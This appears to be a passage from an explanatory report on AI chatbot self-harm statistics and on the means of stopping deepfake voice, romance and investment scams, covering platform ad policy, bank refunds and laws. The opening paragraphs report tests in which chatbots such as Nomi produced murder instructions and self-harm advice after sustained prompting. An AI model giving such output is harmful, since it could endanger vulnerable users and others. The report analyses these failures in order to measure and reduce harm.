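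The category also includes at least one test in which nobody was hurt, whereas the Raine case involved a death. An IT professional tested a chatbot called Nomi, which produced instructions for murder after sustained prompting. This is a good reason to doubt Nomi's safeguards, because a person with violent intentions could have done the same thing. But nobody has published how many of the 37 were tests, so the number can't be used as a count of people harmed.

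Cybernews also ran its own tests and found that several language models could still give advice related to self-harm when prompted in particular ways. TechRound presented these results alongside the 37 incidents, which makes the two hard to tell apart, while Voice&Data described the tests as separate research. They do appear to be separate, so their results don't belong in the database's case count.

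Such tests can show that a safeguard fails under certain conditions, but not how often it fails in ordinary use, because testers choose prompts likely to make it fail. The press accounts also gave no failure rates for individual models, so the tests can't help rank ChatGPT against its competitors.

### How two self-harm entries became twelve

Researchers have tried to separate the number of database entries from the underlying risk for only one type of chatbot harm, self-harm. As part of this work, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that 4 million US conversations in 2025 included a harmful response. They also used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and found 12 matching entries for 2025 and two for 2024.

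The entries for the two years are quite different. Both from 2024 concern individual people who died by suicide. The 12 from 2025 break down as follows:

- Six concern individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts.
- Three report safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful responses.
- Three are composites, which describe a pattern across many people or conversations.

One composite covers a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a site where people talk to AI characters. A second covers OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the third covers an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. The language model estimated that the 12 entries together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, nearly all of them from the second and third composites.

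The same data therefore give three very different growth figures for 2024 to 2025. Matching entries rose sixfold, individual cases rose threefold, and the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold. The last figure mostly reflects two new entries with very large case numbers.

The gap was even bigger in the OECD's monitor, where a search found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed composites and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

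To estimate the real number of conversations, they started with a figure from OpenAI. It reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to their estimate of US users of all chatbots, which grew from about 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbots gave a response that OpenAI considered undesirable:

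| Period | Undesirable responses |
| --- | --- |
| January 2024 to July 2025 | About 60% |
| August to September 2025 | About 20% |
| October to December 2025 | About 8% |

Adding up the months gave these yearly totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
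| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by nearly half |

On this estimate, chatbots became safer per conversation while the total number of harmful conversations grew. Mengesha and colleagues call this trend "mitigating" and have medium confidence in it. It appeared in 59% of their model's simulations. In another 10%, both the total and the risk per conversation rose, and in the remaining 32%, the trend was too unclear to classify.

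The number of entries grew much faster than the estimated harm. The database had about 0.8 matching entries per million harmful conversations in 2024 and 3 per million in 2025, so a harmful conversation became about 3.6 times as likely to have an entry. If we count only individual cases, it became 1.8 times as likely. The lawsuits and the news coverage of them probably explain some of this increase. The risk per conversation may have fallen, though someone who looked only at the number of entries could easily conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous to talk to.

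The estimate relies heavily on OpenAI, which supplied the 0.15% figure, defined an undesirable response, tested its own models, and benefits if the results show improvement. It ran those tests on deliberately difficult conversations, so the rates may be too high for ordinary ones. The models can also do worse in very long conversations, which feature in many of the reported deaths. Some people also choose older models over the default.

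Other chatbots may not have improved at the same pace. ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80% to about 60% over the two years, so the results depended more on companies that had published less. As of May 2026, Google hadn't released a comparable figure for Gemini. Character.AI had 45 million monthly users in 2025, far fewer than ChatGPT, but it is popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the best-known cases. An average across all chatbots could hide a growing risk to teenagers.

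## What could stop these scams?

Someone could interrupt a deepfake scam at four points: when the scammer makes the fake, delivers it, uses it to persuade the victim, or collects the money. Only the measures at the first point depend on the scammer using AI. An identity check on advertisers, a call to the relative being impersonated, or a bank's delay on the payment would work equally well against an actor or a stolen photograph. But each measure misses at least one of the three common scams: the family emergency call, the celebrity romance, and the celebrity investment offer.

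### Making the fake

A voice-cloning service can ask for proof that the speaker has agreed to have their voice cloned. In a strict check, the speaker reads out a sentence that the service has just generated, and software compares the recording with the sample the customer wants to clone. A scammer who only has a clip of someone's daughter from social media can't pass this check. In a weak check, the customer only ticks a box. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organization, examined six voice-cloning products in early 2025 and found that four had no technical way to confirm consent.

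Even if every company adopted the strict check, scammers could still run free cloning software on their own computers. Consent checks therefore probably stop more amateurs than organized gangs in all three scams.

A camera, editing program or AI generator can attach Content Credentials, a record of how it made or changed a file, with a cryptographic signature that reveals later tampering. A social network could read the record and tell viewers that AI made a video. But criminals can use a generator that attaches no record, or strip the record out. A missing record proves little, because most genuine videos don't have one either.

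Raza points out that messaging apps re-encode uploaded files, which can destroy watermarks, and that a live phone call carries no signature to verify. Content Credentials would therefore not help against fake emergency calls or most romance scams, since romance scammers send their fakes in private chats. They could do more against fraudulent investment ads if platforms required valid credentials from anyone who advertises with a public figure's face.

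### Delivering it

Many investment offers reach people as paid advertisements, which the platform could refuse to run. In late 2024, Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, projected that about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, according to internal documents. Reuters reported the projection on 6 November 2025 in an article reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

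The $16 billion includes revenue from ads for things other than fraud, such as illegal casinos and banned medical products. A narrower estimate covers only scam ads with clear signs of fraud. Meta showed users about 15 billion of these a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them, or roughly $1.28 per thousand showings. At that price, $10,000 from a single victim would pay for nearly eight million showings. Reuters did not report how many of the ads used deepfakes.

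Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged other suspected scammers higher prices, which was meant to discourage them but also offset some of the revenue Meta lost. Some large advertisers could collect more than 500 strikes before Meta shut them down. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers reportedly could not take any action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million.

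Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that the 0.15% was not a hard limit, that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. The drop in reports could mean that there were fewer scams or that people had given up reporting them. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scammers' messages.

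Many regulators want platforms to verify every advertiser's identity, so that banned scammers can't return under a new name. Taiwan and Singapore require this. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam ads there by up to 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reported much larger falls, of 96% for investment scam ads and 94% for impersonation ads. But the ministry was describing the combined effect of its stricter rules, including the threat of a $180,000 fine for each unverified scam ad. It had also built an AI system to scan ads and set up a portal for public reports. Meta's figure is probably the better estimate of the effect of verification alone.

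Horwitz also tested Meta's controls by running ads in which he asked viewers if they wanted to earn 10% a week. He bought the ads through resellers after telling them he meant to break the rules. The ads reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Meta's system didn't let him advertise in Taiwan or Singapore.

Verifying advertisers in one country moves some of the fraud to others. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the ads more often elsewhere, and Meta's staff concluded that the harm moved too. They estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue (about $7.9 billion in 2024). Stone said verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other tools. Scammers can get around it with rented accounts or AI-generated identity documents.

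Takedown duties require a platform to respond within a set time after somebody reports a running ad. Taiwan's regulators, for example, demanded a response within 24 hours for financial fraud. Regulators may struggle to tell how well this works. In Japan, Meta's staff identified the searches people used to find scams in its public ad library, ran them repeatedly, and deleted the scams they found. This removed real scams, but it also made the remaining ones look rarer than they were. Stone denied that the practice was misleading.

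Checks on advertisers don't stop emergency-call scams or romance scams that start with a message. Meta estimated that its users faced 22 billion unpaid scam attempts a day, such as false dating profiles, compared with the 15 billion scam ads. According to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), 58% of the UK scams in which victims sent the money themselves started online in the first half of 2026, but these accounted for only 33% of the losses. Scams that started by phone or text accounted for another 33%.

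### Did researchers build the wrong detectors?

Phones and social networks could warn people about fakes automatically if detectors were reliable enough, but detectors still do badly on phone audio and everyday video. *The Deepfakes We Missed*, a position paper by Raza from May 2026, argues that researchers prepared for fake videos of politicians that would swing elections, while most of the harm came from voice scams and from sexual images that people made of classmates and acquaintances.

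Raza sorted 438 papers on deepfakes from 2017 to 2025 by their main subject. Of these, 389 dealt with a specific threat:

| Subject | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face-swapped or talking-head video of public figures | 276 | 71% |
| Synthetic or cloned voices | 111 | 29% |
| Sexual images of private people | 1 | Under 1% |
| Fakes spread through messaging apps | 1 | Under 1% |
| Live calls and streams | 0 | 0% |

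Nearly all the voice papers tested detectors on finished recordings, so they don't show whether the detectors could warn someone during a call. Of 13 widely used test collections, ten contain faces or talking heads, and none tests detectors under live conditions.

Raza found no documented case of a deepfake video deciding the result of a 2024 election. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, counted 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. A wave of sexual deepfakes in South Korea in 2024 affected more than 500 schools.

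The evidence on voice scams is weaker. Raza, citing the FBI, describes voice-clone calls as the fastest-growing deepfake harm by reported loss. But the FBI didn't track AI separately until 2025. That year, it recorded about $5 million in losses from family distress calls of any kind, far less than the $632 million in AI-related investment complaints.

Many deepfake investment ads show a public figure's face, the kind of fake that most of the 276 papers study. In this category, Raza discusses only the harm from political video, not these ads. The bigger problem for fraud may therefore be that the detectors fail outside the laboratory, even on the kind of fake that researchers designed them to catch.

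The paper count is also approximate, because a keyword program sorted the papers and nobody checked a sample by hand. The search found few papers from security conferences, where some work on scams appears. Raza calculates that if every uncertain label wrongly favored public-figure video, its share would fall from 71% to about half, but it would still be the largest category.

Raza wants researchers to build detectors that can warn people during a phone call and compare the caller's voice with samples of the person they claim to be. The comparison could also expose a human impersonator working without AI.

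### Persuading the victim

The simplest defense against a false emergency call is to hang up and call the relative on a number already saved in the phone. A family can also agree on a code word in advance and ask the caller for it, since even a good imitation won't help a scammer who doesn't know the word.

There is little direct evidence of how often either method works. Sharon Brightwell's callers said the police had her daughter's phone, which made calling it seem pointless, but their second demand failed once the family reached the real daughter. A code word might have exposed the first call if Brightwell had remembered to ask for it and hadn't accepted shock as an excuse for forgetting it.

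British figures give some indirect support for public education. Cases in which criminals posed as the police, a bank or another organization fell by 16% in the first half of 2025, and losses fell by 14%. UK Finance (2025) credited this partly to education campaigns. But Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for Britain's payments regulator, found no evidence that changes in consumer behavior had affected reported fraud. Better checks by banks could also explain the fall. Education may also work less well against scams that imitate relatives, because people may find it harder to distrust a crying daughter than a supposed bank official.

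The British campaign Take Five tells people to stop and think because, in UK Finance's words, "only criminals will try to rush or panic you". This advice suits fake emergency calls but not romance scams, in which the scammer spends weeks building trust. Victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realize what is happening, according to UK Finance (2026). A fan contacted by someone posing as Jason Momoa also can't use a saved number or code word to check who it is.

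A callback doesn't help much with an investment ad either. People can check whether a regulator has authorized the company behind an offer, but in the New Zealand "pump and dump", the shares and trading platforms were real.

### Moving the money

Stronger passwords don't stop a scam if the account holder makes the payment. Chua (2026) reported in *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* that eight in ten scam victims in Singapore handed over the money themselves.

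A bank can instead look for unusual payments. Its software estimates the risk from signs such as the amount, the recipient's account and the customer's habits. If the risk is high, the bank can show a warning, hold the payment, or have a specialist call the customer. Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual. Getting the money back later is much harder. Frontier Economics found that the victims' banks recovered only 16% of the money in claims that qualified for a refund.

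Refund rules give banks a financial reason to stop these payments. Since October 2024, British banks and other payment companies have had to refund most people who are tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half, so a bank also loses money when a scammer uses one of its accounts.

The two main British sources disagree about whether fraud has fallen since then:

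| | Frontier Economics | UK Finance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payments covered | Domestic transfers through Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers | A wider range, including international and business payments |
| Date used | When the victim paid | When the bank closed the claim |
| Result | Losses about 21% below the 2023 level, or £73 million a year | Losses up 19% in 2025 and 22% in the first half of 2026 |

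Both could be right about 2025, because some of the claims banks closed that year may have been for payments made before the rules began. This explanation becomes less convincing as time passes. The rules had been in force for well over a year by the start of 2026, yet the losses UK Finance counted kept rising.

Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months, and it says it can't yet judge the effect of refund rules on investment scams. UK Finance argues that this method undercounts romance scams as well. The evidence that refund rules reduce fraud is therefore weakest for investment and romance scams, two of the three considered here.

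The rules applied to all banks at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected banks for comparison. But losses fell most at the companies that previously had the highest fraud rates, which suggests that the rules had some effect. Some of the fraud may have moved to international transfers, which the rules don't cover. Losses from those transfers rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If all of that increase was fraud that had moved abroad, it would offset more than half of the £73 million reduction.

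The rules have more clearly succeeded in getting victims refunded. According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), in the first 18 months banks refunded 88% of the money lost in scams that the rules cover, and they rejected 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care. But the rules covered only 301,500 of the 438,300 claims. In UK Finance's broader figures for the first half of 2026, victims got back 65% of their losses, Business Quarter reported.

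The regulator and the banks also disagree about reimbursement. David Geale, who heads the Payment Systems Regulator, defended his agency's policy, saying the evidence was clear that reimbursement was working. Ruth Ray of UK Finance, which represents the banks that pay for reimbursement, said refunds were "not stopping fraud" and that technology and telecoms companies had to do more.

All three types of scam could get around such rules, even in a country that had them:

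- Brightwell paid in cash, so there was no transfer to hold or refund.
- The widow in Cambridgeshire lost more than £500,000. If she had made a single claim under the rules, the most her bank would have had to refund was £85,000, or 17% of £500,000. Payments abroad or to a cryptocurrency exchange would not have counted, and neither would transfers within the same bank, according to Which? (2026), a British consumer group.
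- Victims of a pump and dump may only move money to their own brokerage accounts, while the rules cover payments to accounts outside the victim's control.

### Laws in force in December 2026

Ordinary fraud laws already cover deepfake scams, because it is a crime to lie to someone to get their money, with or without AI. Newer laws mainly add duties for platforms and AI companies. The most relevant ones are:

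| Place | Law | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Federal wire fraud law | Punishes fraud by phone or internet |
| United States | Federal Communications Commission ruling, February 2024 | Applies the limits on robocalls to AI-generated voices |
| United States | TAKE IT DOWN Act, platform duties since May 2026 | Makes platforms remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours of a valid request, but doesn't cover fraud |
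| Pennsylvania | Digital forgery law, 2025 | Makes it a crime to create or share a deepfake in order to defraud someone |
| European Union | Digital Services Act, fully applicable since February 2024 | Requires platforms to act on reports of illegal content, and the largest ones to reduce wider risks |
| European Union | AI Act, deepfake disclosure rules since August 2026 | Requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, with some exceptions |
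| Britain | Fraud Act 2006 | Punishes false statements made for gain (in England, Wales and Northern Ireland) |
| Britain | Online Safety Act, duties on illegal content since March 2025 | Requires platforms to reduce the risk of fraud in what users post |
| Britain | Refund rules, October 2024 | Make banks refund many scam victims |

Disclosure rules do little against fraud, since a scammer who is already breaking the law won't label a fake.

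American victims have fewer ways to recover their money. Banks must refund transfers a thief made without permission, but generally not those the customer made after being deceived. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects platforms from most claims over content that other people post, though courts have disagreed about how far this covers advertising. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the US Virgin Islands had sued Meta, alleging that it profited from scams. Meta disputes the allegation.

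The European Commission has formally asked Meta how it manages scam ads, and a Commission spokesman said there were "doubts about compliance". In November 2025, EU lawmakers agreed on payment rules that would make platforms compensate banks in some cases if they leave up fraudulent content that someone has reported. Those rules don't apply yet.

Britain's Online Safety Act contains separate duties on paid scam ads, but these haven't taken effect either. UK Finance was still asking the communications regulator, Ofcom, for stronger rules on advertising in November 2026. Since September 2025, a large organization in Britain can be criminally liable if an employee, agent or other "associated person" commits fraud to benefit it. MoneyWeek's *Scammers steal over £600 million from Brits* said this made it illegal for bigger firms to profit from fraud, which is too broad. A scammer who only buys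 an ad is a customer of the platform and probably wouldn't count as an associated person.
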